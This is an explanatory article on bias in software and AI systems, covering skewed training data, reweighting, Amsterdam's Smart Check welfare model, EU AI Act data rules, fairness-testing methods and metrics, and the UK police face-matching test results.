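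Such a function can run without errors and look finished, and developers tend to accept AI suggestions too readily. In résumé tests by Keita and colleagues, language models proposed higher salaries for men. This is a reason to suspect that similar assumptions could enter code, but it isn't direct evidence, because the tests measured the models' answers and not programs they had written.

A reviewer can search generated code for every protected attribute and for likely proxies such as postcodes, then ask who decided to use each one. Some uses are legitimate, since a pension calculator needs a person's age. The reviewer can also request the same function several times. If one version uses sex and another doesn't, the team should decide whether to use it rather than leave that to the model. The team can then write the decision into the request, along with the kinds of names and addresses the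 code must accept.

### Whether every design favours someone

Any design will suit some people better than others, so every product could be called biased. Maghool and Ceravolo argue that bias has meaning only relative to a goal or reference standard and is not an objective property of a system. Their argument is a good reason for a team to state its standard, but it doesn't make every difference acceptable.

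Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition of bias, which Simon and colleagues quote, is more help here. It requires a system to discriminate "systematically and unfairly", by denying people something good or giving them a bad outcome on "unreasonable or inappropriate" grounds. A reviewer can turn this into three questions:

- Does the disadvantage keep falling on the same group, or does it affect people more or less at random?
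- Does it cost them something that matters, such as money, time or access to a service?
- Does the system's purpose require it, or could another design serve the purpose at a reasonable cost?

A difference in how well a design serves people is unfair if it is systematic, matters to those affected, and can be avoided at a reasonable cost. Professional video-editing software that takes weeks to learn favours people with time to spare, but much of its complexity is necessary for what it does. An equally difficult form for a council hardship grant would be unfair, because the council can collect the same facts with a simpler one. The name check that rejects "Mohammed" because it doesn't match "Muhammad" is also unfair, since the council could verify the account in another way.

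Some cases are open to argument. A form available only in English puts people who read it poorly at a disadvantage. The team may be able to afford translating it into the three most common other languages in the area, but probably not into a hundred, and a telephone interpreter might serve everyone else. Because the team that would pay for a change has an interest in calling it too expensive, it should record its reasons for rejecting one and have people outside the team review them, preferably including some who have trouble with the form.

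## Training bias in data and models

Training bias refers to faults in the examples a model learns from. The examples may include too few people from a group, have labels that are less accurate for one group, contain features that reveal a protected attribute, or mix groups that the model should treat separately. Model bias comes from the model itself and can appear even when the data are sound.

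### Too few examples of a group

If a bank's app compares customers' selfies with their passport photos using a model trained mostly on pictures of young people, it may often fail to recognise an 80-year-old customer. *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* attributes such gaps partly to developers' habit of using whatever data are easiest to get, and partly to their assumption that people like themselves represent everyone.

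Ahmad and colleagues measure the gap with a selection ratio, which is a group's share of the training data divided by its share of the population. If people over 70 make up 2% of the pictures and 12% of the bank's customers, the ratio is 0.17. The population should be the people who will use the system, who may differ from the country as a whole.

A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that the data are adequate. If 0.5% of customers have severe facial burns, a representative sample of 2,000 pictures would include about ten such faces, too few for the model to learn much from. A reviewer should check the number of examples as well as the ratio, and the team may have to collect far more pictures of a small group than its share of customers would suggest. Duplicating the ten pictures would give them more influence but wouldn't add any new faces.

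### Labels that are wrong more often for one group

Labels can be faulty even if every group is well represented. For example, a call centre might pay people to mark old messages as "angry" or "calm", then use them to train a model that sends angry customers to senior staff. If the labellers mistake some non-native speakers' blunt phrasing for anger, they might mislabel 20% of non-native speakers' messages but only 5% of everyone else's.

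A model that judged every message correctly would then agree with only 80% of the labels for non-native speakers, and a test against those labels would count its correct answers on the other 20% as errors.

To find this fault, the team can have a second person label a few hundred messages from each group without seeing the first labels, then compare how often the two labellers disagree in each group. The second labeller should know how members of each group write, because two people with the same misconception will agree on the wrong label. This check won't reveal labels that accurately record a discriminatory decision, which are a case of historical bias.

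### Features that reveal a protected attribute

A feature is a piece of information a model uses to make predictions. Some features act as proxies for a protected attribute and can lead to what lawyers call indirect discrimination. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) says this occurs when a seemingly neutral criterion or practice puts members of a protected group at an unfair disadvantage. For example, a company might use applicants' past months of part-time work to predict who will stay longest. If more women than men in its applicant pool have worked part-time, the model can give women lower scores even if its data doesn't include anyone's sex.

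A team can check for proxies by training a second model to guess the protected attribute from the other features. If half the applicants are women and the second model guesses sex correctly 85% of the time, deleting the "sex" column removed little information. The main model could therefore still discriminate by sex, though this test doesn't prove that it does. The team can then remove the most revealing features, retrain the main model, and see whether the gap between groups shrinks and how much accuracy the model loses. A large loss doesn't automatically justify keeping a feature, because the labels used to measure accuracy may contain the same bias.

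### Groups that should not be pooled

The same measurement can mean different things in different groups. *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* gives the example of HbA1c, a blood measure for diagnosing and monitoring diabetes. Its levels vary in complex ways between ethnic groups, so a single model for all patients is likely to be wrong for some of them. The paper calls this aggregation bias, and it can occur even when the data include equal numbers from each group.

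The fault becomes much harder to correct if the team merges records from several clinics and drops the column for ethnicity. Before doing so, the team should compare how the measurement relates to the illness in each ethnic group. If the relationship differs, the team should keep the column or, better, find a measurement that explains the difference directly.

### How a model can be biased with sound data

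Most training procedures look for the model with the lowest average error. If 90% of the people in the data belong to group A and 10% to group B, the quantity to minimise is:

overall error = 0.9 × (error rate in A) + 0.1 × (error rate in B)

Reducing group A's error rate by one percentage point therefore counts as much as reducing group B's by nine.

Suppose a clinic screens 900 people from group A and 100 from group B with a blood test. These shares match the population, and every reading and diagnosis is correct. People are ill if their reading is above 50 in group A or above 40 in group B. Between 40 and 50 there are 90 healthy people from group A and 20 ill people from group B. The developers use training to choose between cutoffs of 40 and 50, and the model flags everyone above the chosen cutoff, whichever group they belong to.

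| Cutoff | Healthy people in A wrongly flagged | Ill people in B missed | Overall error | Average of the two groups' error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 20 | 2% | 10% |
| 40 | 90 | 0 | 9% | 5% |

A procedure that minimises overall error will choose 50. The clinic could then report 98% accuracy, even though the model is wrong about a fifth of group B. Screening ten times as many people in the same proportions wouldn't change the choice.

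The developers could change the objective so that each group's error rate counts equally. Training would then set the cutoff at 40, which would find all the ill people in group B but send 90 healthy people from group A for unnecessary tests. They could instead change the form of the model to allow a separate cutoff for each group. This would remove every error, but the clinic would need to know each patient's group. In other fields, such as hiring, the law may not allow different cutoffs.

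The clinic's problem resembles the pooling of groups in diabetes data. The fault is at least partly in the model if the records show each person's group and a different model could use that information, but it is in the data if the team has deleted that information.

Settings can have a similar effect. For example, a developer might sensibly stop a program from creating any rule that applies to fewer than 50 people in the training data, to avoid rules based on coincidences. But if only 30 disabled applicants have employment gaps for medical reasons, the program can't create a rule for them and will treat their gaps like anyone else's. The reviewer can ask the team to retrain with a lower minimum and compare the results for disabled applicants.

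### Reweighting the data

One common way of reweighting training data makes each record count in proportion to a weight w, which depends on the person's group g and label y:

w(g,y) = P(g)P(y) / P(g,y)

P(g) is the share of people in the group, P(y) is the share with the label, and P(g,y) is the share with both. The numerator is the share that would have both if group and label were unrelated. Combinations rarer than this get a weight above 1, and more common ones get a weight below 1.

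Suppose a dataset covers 1,000 past applicants for a training scheme, and those whom assessors judged suitable have a positive label. Group A has 600 applicants, 300 of them with positive labels. Group B has 400, of whom 100 have positive labels. Group B makes up 40% of the applicants, 40% of all labels are positive, and 10% of the applicants are in group B with a positive label. The weight for group B's positives is (0.4 × 0.4) / 0.1 = 1.6.

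| Group and label | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |
| A, negative | 300 | 1.2 | 360 |
| B, positive | 100 | 1.6 | 160 |
| B, negative | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |

Before reweighting, 50% of group A and 25% of group B had positive labels. Afterwards the weighted share is 40% in both, so knowing someone's group no longer helps to predict their label. A postcode that reveals only a person's group also becomes useless for prediction on its own. The team needs to know people's groups during training, but not when the model makes decisions.

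Reweighting doesn't correct any labels. Suppose the assessors ignored foreign qualifications and so wrongly rejected 100 suitable people in group B. After reweighting, those people still count as 80 negative examples. The people in group B whom the assessors accepted will count for more, but the model will still learn to reject applicants with foreign qualifications.

Reweighting also doesn't help with under-representation, because the weighted total for group B is still 400. It can make the model worse if a group has very few positive labels. If group B had four positive labels instead of 100, each would get a weight of about 30, and the model's treatment of the group could depend heavily on those four people.

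If the original labels were right and the groups did differ, equalising the labels across groups would introduce an error. A lender that did this with repayment records would overestimate how many people in group B could repay, and might give some of them loans they can't afford.

Equal rates in the training data also don't guarantee equal decisions, because the model uses other features too. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) adds that reweighting can't guarantee a harmless outcome, since harm also depends on how and in what setting people use a system.

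### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried reweighting on a model called Smart Check, which it began designing in 2019. The model was meant to replace the caseworkers who decided which welfare applications needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank records or make unannounced home visits. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases.

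The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

The data still had serious faults. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. More than half the people in the training data had this label, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

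The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. It chose to compare groups by the share of applicants the model wrongly flagged, which was 17.7% for people without Dutch nationality and 13.7% for people with it. The share for applicants with a non-Western nationality was almost twice that for applicants with a Western one. Leaving nationality out of the model's features had not prevented these differences.

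The choice of measure mattered too. The model was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch applicants it flagged and 33.3% of the other applicants it flagged, so comparing those figures would have shown the opposite bias.

The city then reweighted the training data by nationality. Among people labelled investigation-worthy, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse for everyone else. On the earlier applications, the gap between the two groups almost vanished. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

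In 2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. Lighthouse Reports says it lasted from June to August, while the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register gives April to July. The table shows which applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| Who or what chose the applications | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
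| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, earlier applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The pilot also failed on its other aims. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model's threshold for flagging an application was too low. This is plausible, because cases worth investigating were much more common in the training data than in reality. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but it's unclear why the bias changed direction.

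The difference between women and men may be partly due to chance. If half the pilot's applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 26 more women than men were wrongly flagged. A difference that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in thirteen. The 15% is an assumption, because the published accounts include the ratio but not the rates. Lighthouse Reports also had to rely on totals that the city calculated from confidential records, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

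Correcting bias against one group can increase bias against another. The first model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the difference grew after the reweighting. The city hadn't checked for this. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a correction for migrants as a whole could still leave the model unfair to migrant women. After any correction, a reviewer should recalculate the results for all the groups the team can identify, including combinations of groups large enough to measure.

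Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the system was not discriminating. He and some colleagues wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with such bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 paid to the consulting firm Deloitte.

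The city was right to stop, since the model had not been shown to be fair and was no more useful than the caseworkers. But the city went back to a process that, according to its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. A team that cancels a biased model still has to check the replacement for bias.

The city lists Smart Check as out of use in its register, but the entry still includes the claim that the model treats groups "more equally" than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. That claim predates the pilot results, although the entry was last changed in September 2025. A reviewer should ask when a team made its fairness claims and what data it based them on.

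### Building on a supplier's model

Amsterdam could at least inspect and reweight its training data. A team that builds on another company's language model usually can't do either, so it has to limit what it uses the model for and check the results.

The first step is to give the model a narrower task. An employer could have it extract each job applicant's qualifications and years of experience, and then rank the applicants with a written rule instead of asking the model to score them. The model may still miss foreign qualifications, but someone can compare its list with the résumé. Checking why one applicant scored 72 and another 68 is much harder. The employer can also remove names and photos before sending a résumé to the model, although proxies will remain in the text.

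The team then needs its own set of test cases, with answers from people it trusts and enough examples from each group it is worried about. It should run them again whenever the supplier changes the model. In the hiring tests by Gao and colleagues, the racial bias changed direction between GPT-3.5-turbo and most later models, so an employer that had corrected for the first bias and then upgraded could have made the second one worse. If the supplier allows it, the team should stay on its current version until it has tested the new one.

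Other bought-in tools can pass on bias in the same way. Ahmad and colleagues cite a study in five US metropolitan areas that found commercial speech-recognition systems had roughly twice the word-error rate for speakers who identified as Black. If an employer uses such a system to transcribe interviews and a language model to summarise them, the summaries can be unfair even if the language model is unbiased. The employer should compare a sample of transcripts from each group with the recordings. Ahmad and colleagues caution against assuming that US results like these apply to Black people elsewhere, because accent, dialect or income may be the cause.

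A language model can also introduce errors when a team uses it to label its own data. If the call centre replaced its human labellers with a model that misreads the same blunt messages, many of its problems would return. The new classifier would learn those mistakes and still make them after the team stopped using the supplier's model. People should therefore check some of the generated labels for each group.

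Fine-tuning means training a supplied model further on a team's own examples, which the team can inspect and reweight. It may correct a fault that appears in those examples, but the team can't assume it has removed what the model learned before. The new examples may also have added a bias of their own, so the team should run its tests on both the original and the fine-tuned model.

For systems that produce text or images, Ahmad and colleagues define a demographic stereotype as a shift in the average output away from an outside standard. Someone has to choose that standard. If a model writes 100 stories about nurses and the nurse is a woman in 95 of them, the team could compare this with the share of women among real nurses or with an even split. One remedy they list is rejection sampling, or generating more outputs than needed and discarding some. A publisher could use this to change the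 mix of nurses without access to the model's training data, but it wouldn't help an employer that needs a fair decision about a single applicant.

If the supplier won't explain how it tested for bias and the team can't test the model well enough, the team should use something else for decisions about people. A simpler model trained on the team's own records may be less capable, but the team can examine its training data.

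### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 10*, as now in force, requires developers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could endanger people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. For systems developed without model training, these duties apply only to the testing data.

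According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

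Checking for bias may require sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) and other older guides discuss Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, which the EU has since replaced with Article 4a. Article 4a (artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows developers to use such data if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The permission now also covers systems that aren't high-risk, but Article 4a doesn't require anyone to check those systems for bias.

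## Testing bias and how to test for unfair behaviour

Testing bias is mostly a failure to test for unfairness that comes from somewhere else, such as a careless design or skewed training data, so the unfairness reaches users. For example, a leisure centre's booking site may require surnames of at least three letters and so reject customers called Ng or Li. The site may still pass 400 automated tests of its calendar and payments, because every made-up customer in the tests has a surname long enough to be accepted. A test with a two-letter surname would reveal the fault, but someone would still have to change the form.

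Fairness testing means running software on chosen inputs to check whether it breaks a stated fairness condition. It is harder than ordinary testing because a single output seldom reveals a fault. A calculator that returns 5 for 2 + 2 is clearly wrong, but one rejected job application doesn't prove discrimination. The tester needs a second application to compare it with, or results for many people.

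### The steps of a fairness test

Researchers divide fairness testing into eight steps, which de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025) list in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*. Suppose a delivery firm uses a program to choose which applicants for driving jobs to interview. It could follow the steps like this:

1. State the condition. For example, the program must select the same share of competent drivers from each group, to within five percentage points.
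2. Choose how to recognise a violation. Testers call this an oracle. Here it depends on knowing who is competent, so during the trial the firm gives every applicant a driving test, whatever the program decides.
3. Obtain inputs. The firm uses real applications and adds made-up ones for groups that rarely apply.
4. Run the program, and keep the inputs, outputs, version number and settings.
5. Check that the test can find faults. Someone makes a copy of the program that deducts points from one group. If the copy passes, the test is too weak.
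6. Report each violation in enough detail for a developer to reproduce it.
7. Repair the program and retest it, partly on applications the developers haven't seen. Otherwise they may fix only the reported cases.
8. Keep testing after release, because the applicants and the program will both change.

The later steps all depend on the condition, so a team whose requirement is just "treat applicants fairly" has to rewrite it before testing.

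### Paired tests

A paired test runs the same case twice and changes only a protected attribute. If the firm's program selects Daniel but rejects Danielle, who has the same driving record, the tester has found a violation without needing to know whether either of them should have been selected.

Themis, a tool that Sainyam Galhotra, Yuriy Brun and Alexandra Meliou presented in 2017, automated this kind of test. The tester lists the valid values for each field, and Themis generates inputs, changes the protected attribute and counts how often the decision changes. For example, changing the sex field might alter the decision for 300 of 10,000 generated applicants, or 3%. The share among real applicants may be quite different, because the generated applicants may not resemble them.

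A program that ignores the sex field will pass every test of this kind, even if it marks down members of women's clubs. The tester can change such proxies too, but changing too few misses discrimination, and changing too many compares two people who differ in ways that matter for the job. Changing one field without checking the others can also create impossible people, such as a father with a record of giving birth. De Souza Santos and colleagues warn that unrealistic cases can cause false alarms.

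Language models need extra care because they may respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose a housing association uses a model to mark repair requests as urgent or routine. A tester submits each of 200 real requests twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B. The mark differs in 20 pairs. These differences could be random, since the mark might change just as often if both copies of each request were identical.

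The direction of the changes is more informative. Random changes should favour each group about equally often. If 16 of the 20 favour group A, the model is probably biased, because chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 85 tests.

The tester should use several names for each group, because any one name may also suggest an age or a social class. The test should use the full prompt from the real product, since small changes in wording can affect the results. Apart from the names, the two versions must have the same wording, since adjectives caused part of the gap in the salary tests by Keita and colleagues. If the model writes replies instead of choosing between two marks, people who can't see the names can rate how helpful each reply is.

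### Four group measures from one table

Group measures compare a program's results for many people. Suppose the delivery firm's trial covers 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and the firm counts everyone who passes the driving test as competent.

| Result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Competent and selected | 400 | 160 |
| Competent but rejected | 100 | 40 |
| Not competent but selected | 100 | 40 |
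| Not competent and rejected | 400 | 760 |

The firm can calculate four common measures from these counts.

| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of all applicants whom the program selects | 500/1,000 = 50% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| True positive rate | Share of competent applicants whom it selects | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of applicants who aren't competent whom it selects | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |
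| Precision | Share of selected applicants who are competent | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |

The ratio of the selection rates is 20/50, or 0.40, which is far below the four-fifths threshold that US regulators use. But the program selects the same share of competent drivers from each group, and selected applicants are equally likely to be competent in either group. Among applicants who can't drive well enough, those in group A are four times as likely to get an interview. The firm could therefore accurately call its program fair or unfair, depending on which measure it uses.

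The selection-rate ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. If a bank approves 99% of one group and 97% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.98, but the second group's rejection rate is three times as high.

### Why the measures conflict

The firm couldn't have made all four measures equal by tuning the program. Let p be the share of a group who are competent (the base rate), PPV the precision, and FNR the false negative rate, which is the share of competent people whom the program rejects. In a group of n people, the program correctly selects n × p × (1 − FNR). For each correct selection it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong selections by the n × (1 − p) people who aren't competent gives the false positive rate:

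FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017 in work on predicting reoffending. In the firm's trial, PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 for both groups, but the base rates are 50% and 20%:

Group A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20

Group B: 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05

If the base rates differ and the program has the same precision and false negative rate for both groups, its false positive rates must differ, unless it never selects anyone wrongly or never selects anyone competent. Even a perfect program would fail the four-fifths test here, because it would select 500 people from group A and 200 from group B.

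The firm could equalise the false positive rates by cutting the wrong selections in group A from 100 to 25. Precision would then be 94% for group A and 80% for group B, so interviewers would have reason to trust selected applicants from group A more than those from group B.

The base rates depend on how the firm decided who was competent. If it held the driving test in manual vans, and more people in group B had learned in automatics, testing in the vans its drivers actually use might bring the base rates closer together and reduce the conflict. A team should check its labels in this way before accepting a conflict as unavoidable.

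### Choosing a measure

The choice of metric should depend mainly on which error does the most harm, and to whom. If the worst outcome is that deserving people miss out on a job or medical treatment, for example, the team should compare true positive rates. For a system that picks people for fraud investigations, the false positive rate is more important, because a wrong flag harms innocent people. Precision matters when staff treat a score as meaning the same thing for everyone. If the team can't trust its labels, or has none, it can still compare selection rates.

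Researchers often give weak reasons for choosing a fairness measure. *How is fairness measured in practice?*, by Putman, Lewis and Rudoler, examined 312 articles that assessed the fairness of prediction algorithms on real data. These articles used 144 mathematically different measures. Researchers justified their choice by citing earlier use of the measure in 75.3% of the articles, and gave evidence that it suited the case in only 4.8%. Two articles involved people who apply the algorithm in their work, and none involved the people it is applied to.

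Only eight of the articles compared an algorithm with human decisions. This comparison is essential when a caseworker or recruiter would otherwise make the decision, as in Amsterdam. Putman and colleagues studied academic articles, so companies may choose their measures differently, but companies probably have more to gain from choosing measures that make their algorithms look good.

Putman and colleagues describe "fairness washing" as running the analysis and then reporting only the measures on which an algorithm does well. A team can guard against this by recording its main measure and tolerance, and why it chose them, before it sees any results. It should still report the other measures, because a large gap in any of them may need an explanation. The delivery firm could also ask some past applicants which errors they consider worst. Their main complaint may be that they never learned why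 the firm rejected them, which none of the four measures covers.

### How many people a test needs

A small test can miss a large gap. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' true error rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting the gap between p₁ and p₂. To distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 5%, the team needs 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group.

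Smaller gaps between groups take many more people to detect. Telling a rate of 10% from one of 7.5% takes about 2,000 people per group. With 50 per group, a test would reliably detect only a gap as large as 5% versus about 24%.

The 430 people must also all be competent drivers, because only competent drivers can be wrongly rejected. Competent drivers make up a fifth of the applicants in group B, so the firm would need about 2,150 applicants from that group, compared with 860 from group A.

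If a group is too small for this, the team can use paired tests and write as many pairs as it needs, though these tests answer a narrower question. It can also combine several months of results or examine every error in the small group by hand. The team should report the range of gaps consistent with its data, since "no significant difference" may just mean that it tested too few people.

### Gender Shades

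In *Gender Shades* (2018), a well-known fairness test, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guessed a person's sex from a photo. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and compared error rates for each combination of sex and skin tone. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

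These products have changed a great deal since then, so the figures are out of date, but the study's influence on testing has lasted longer. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, it prompted the US standards agency NIST to begin assessing in 2019 how face-recognition programs perform for different groups.

Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them, so a product can do well at one and badly at the other. A team that buys face-recognition software should ask for test results that cover the task it needs the software for and the version it will use.

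### The UK test of police face matching

British police use face matching to identify unknown people from sources such as security camera and phone footage. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they run about 25,000 searches a month against about 19 million photos taken in custody. The program gives each comparison a similarity score and returns the faces that score above a chosen threshold.

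The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the government published that December, reports a test of this program. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 photos, most of them real custody photos divided equally among six groups. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photo was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photo wasn't. In the table, a "false match" means that one of those 3,914 searches returned someone above the threshold.

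| Group | False match, threshold 0.70 | False match, 0.80 | False match, 0.85 | Correct match, 0.80 | Correct match, 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
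| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the program found the right person almost equally often in every group, but false matches were far more common for Black women than for White women. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the correct-match rate fell to 83.0% for Black men, compared with 99.0% for Asian men. No threshold in the test was best for every group on both measures.

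Combining groups would have hidden much of this. At a threshold of 0.80, the false-match rate was 5.5% for Black people overall, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

### How certain the laboratory's figures are

The statement that false matches are almost 100 times as common for Black women as for White women comes from rates of 9.9% and 0.1%. The laboratory ran roughly 800 of these searches for White women, so 0.1% is about one false match, which is too few to give a reliable ratio. The rate for Black women is more reliable. Its margin of error is about five percentage points, so even the lowest plausible rate is near 5%.

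The laboratory used about ten photos of each volunteer. Photos of the same person tend to cause the same errors, so although the test included thousands of searches, the margin of error for the overall false-match rate is about what 1,000 searches for different people would have given. In any test with several cases per person, a reviewer should count the people as well as the cases.

The laboratory considers a system equitable if the differences between groups are absent, not statistically significant, or of no consequence to the people affected. The second criterion is too lenient, because almost any system can pass if the test is small enough. At a threshold of 0.90, the program found 90.1% of Black women and 83.0% of Black men. With 60 women and 51 men in the test, this seven-point gap narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), but it could well be real.

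Tests of another police system gave unclear results for a similar reason. According to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, a separate National Physical Laboratory study of the same live cameras found that they were most likely to match Black men correctly and least likely to match White men. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the laboratory's study neither confirmed nor ruled out a bias.

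The database test also had easier conditions than police work. The volunteers came from acting agencies and the police cadets, and their photos were mostly sharp and well lit. The real database is about a hundred times larger, which gives each search more chances of a false match. The results apply only to version 5.5 of the software, which its maker released in 2020 and has updated several times since.

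### Who is harmed by a false match

A false match harms the person whose custody photo the program wrongly returns, not the unknown person in the search photo. These two people usually belong to the same group, so the differences between groups in the table mean that Black women in the database are at greater risk of becoming suspects.

The risk also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated who would be ranked first in searches that return a false match at a threshold of 0.70. If the police ran equal numbers of searches for each of the six groups, 37% of these people would be Black women and 4% would be White men. If searches followed the pattern of arrests, 9% would be Black women and 29% would be White men. The laboratory concludes that the mix of groups searched for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does.

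This is true of the totals, but it doesn't show that the algorithm is fair. Black women made up 1% of the arrests in the laboratory's calculation, and White men made up 69%. The program therefore increased Black women's share ninefold and more than halved White men's.

### What the police did with the results

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council's documents show that the change also cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change a month later.

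We can't tell from this fall how many useful leads the police lost, because a potential match can be the wrong person. In the laboratory test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the rate of correct matches by only about seven percentage points. The loss in real searches was probably greater, since blurred pictures tend to get lower scores. To judge the trade-off, the police would have needed to check how many of the lost matches were correct, and for which groups.

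The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the Home Office says that test searches at the police threshold returned the right person over 99% of the time when that person was in the database. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reached that rate. The police were therefore probably using a threshold at which the false-match rate for Black women was at least 10%.

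The data-protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator sooner, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. By then the police had a test result and had chosen to accept the risk, without giving the people at risk a say.

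The Home Office argues that trained staff check every potential match and that officers must find other evidence before they act. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people the police had questioned by mistake. The laboratory tested only the algorithm, so its results can't show how well the human checks work.

Police inspectors later found weaknesses in those checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. Some investigators didn't know that a match was a lead, not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

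A team that depends on human review should test the reviewers as well. The police could give officers lists of faces without telling them that the right person is missing, and compare how often they pick someone from each group. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it says can run at settings with no significant differences between groups. The police should still test it at the threshold they intend to use, with pictures as poor as the ones they receive.

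### How software teams test for fairness

De Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed 22 people working on four AI projects at a large South American software company, including a sign-language translator and a face-recognition product. They had planned to focus on testers, but found that other staff were doing much of the testing. The final group included nine data scientists and only four testers.

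Some participants tried the system on people who differed in skin tone or mobility, some examined how it handled unfamiliar inputs, and some looked for groups missing from the data. They mostly improvised their methods. One participant altered the shirts, positions and hands in pictures of people signing, which is close to a paired test if the tester changes one thing at a time.

Several participants relied on ordinary measures such as accuracy, precision and recall (also called the true positive rate). These measure fairness only if the team calculates them separately for each group. Participants also admitted they hadn't thoroughly tested how their models performed under large changes in conditions, such as lighting. This can be a fairness problem if the changes affect some users more than others. For example, a sign-language translator tested only in a bright office may fail people who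 use it in poorly lit homes.

De Souza Santos and colleagues identified five obstacles:

- The data contained too few people from some groups.
- Deadlines left too little time. One participant said the pressure for quick results "impaired the critical analysis of the bias".
- Teams lacked suitable tools and clear measures.
- Few people on the teams knew how to test for fairness, and some teams weren't diverse enough to notice certain problems.
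- Models gave unpredictable answers that testers couldn't explain.

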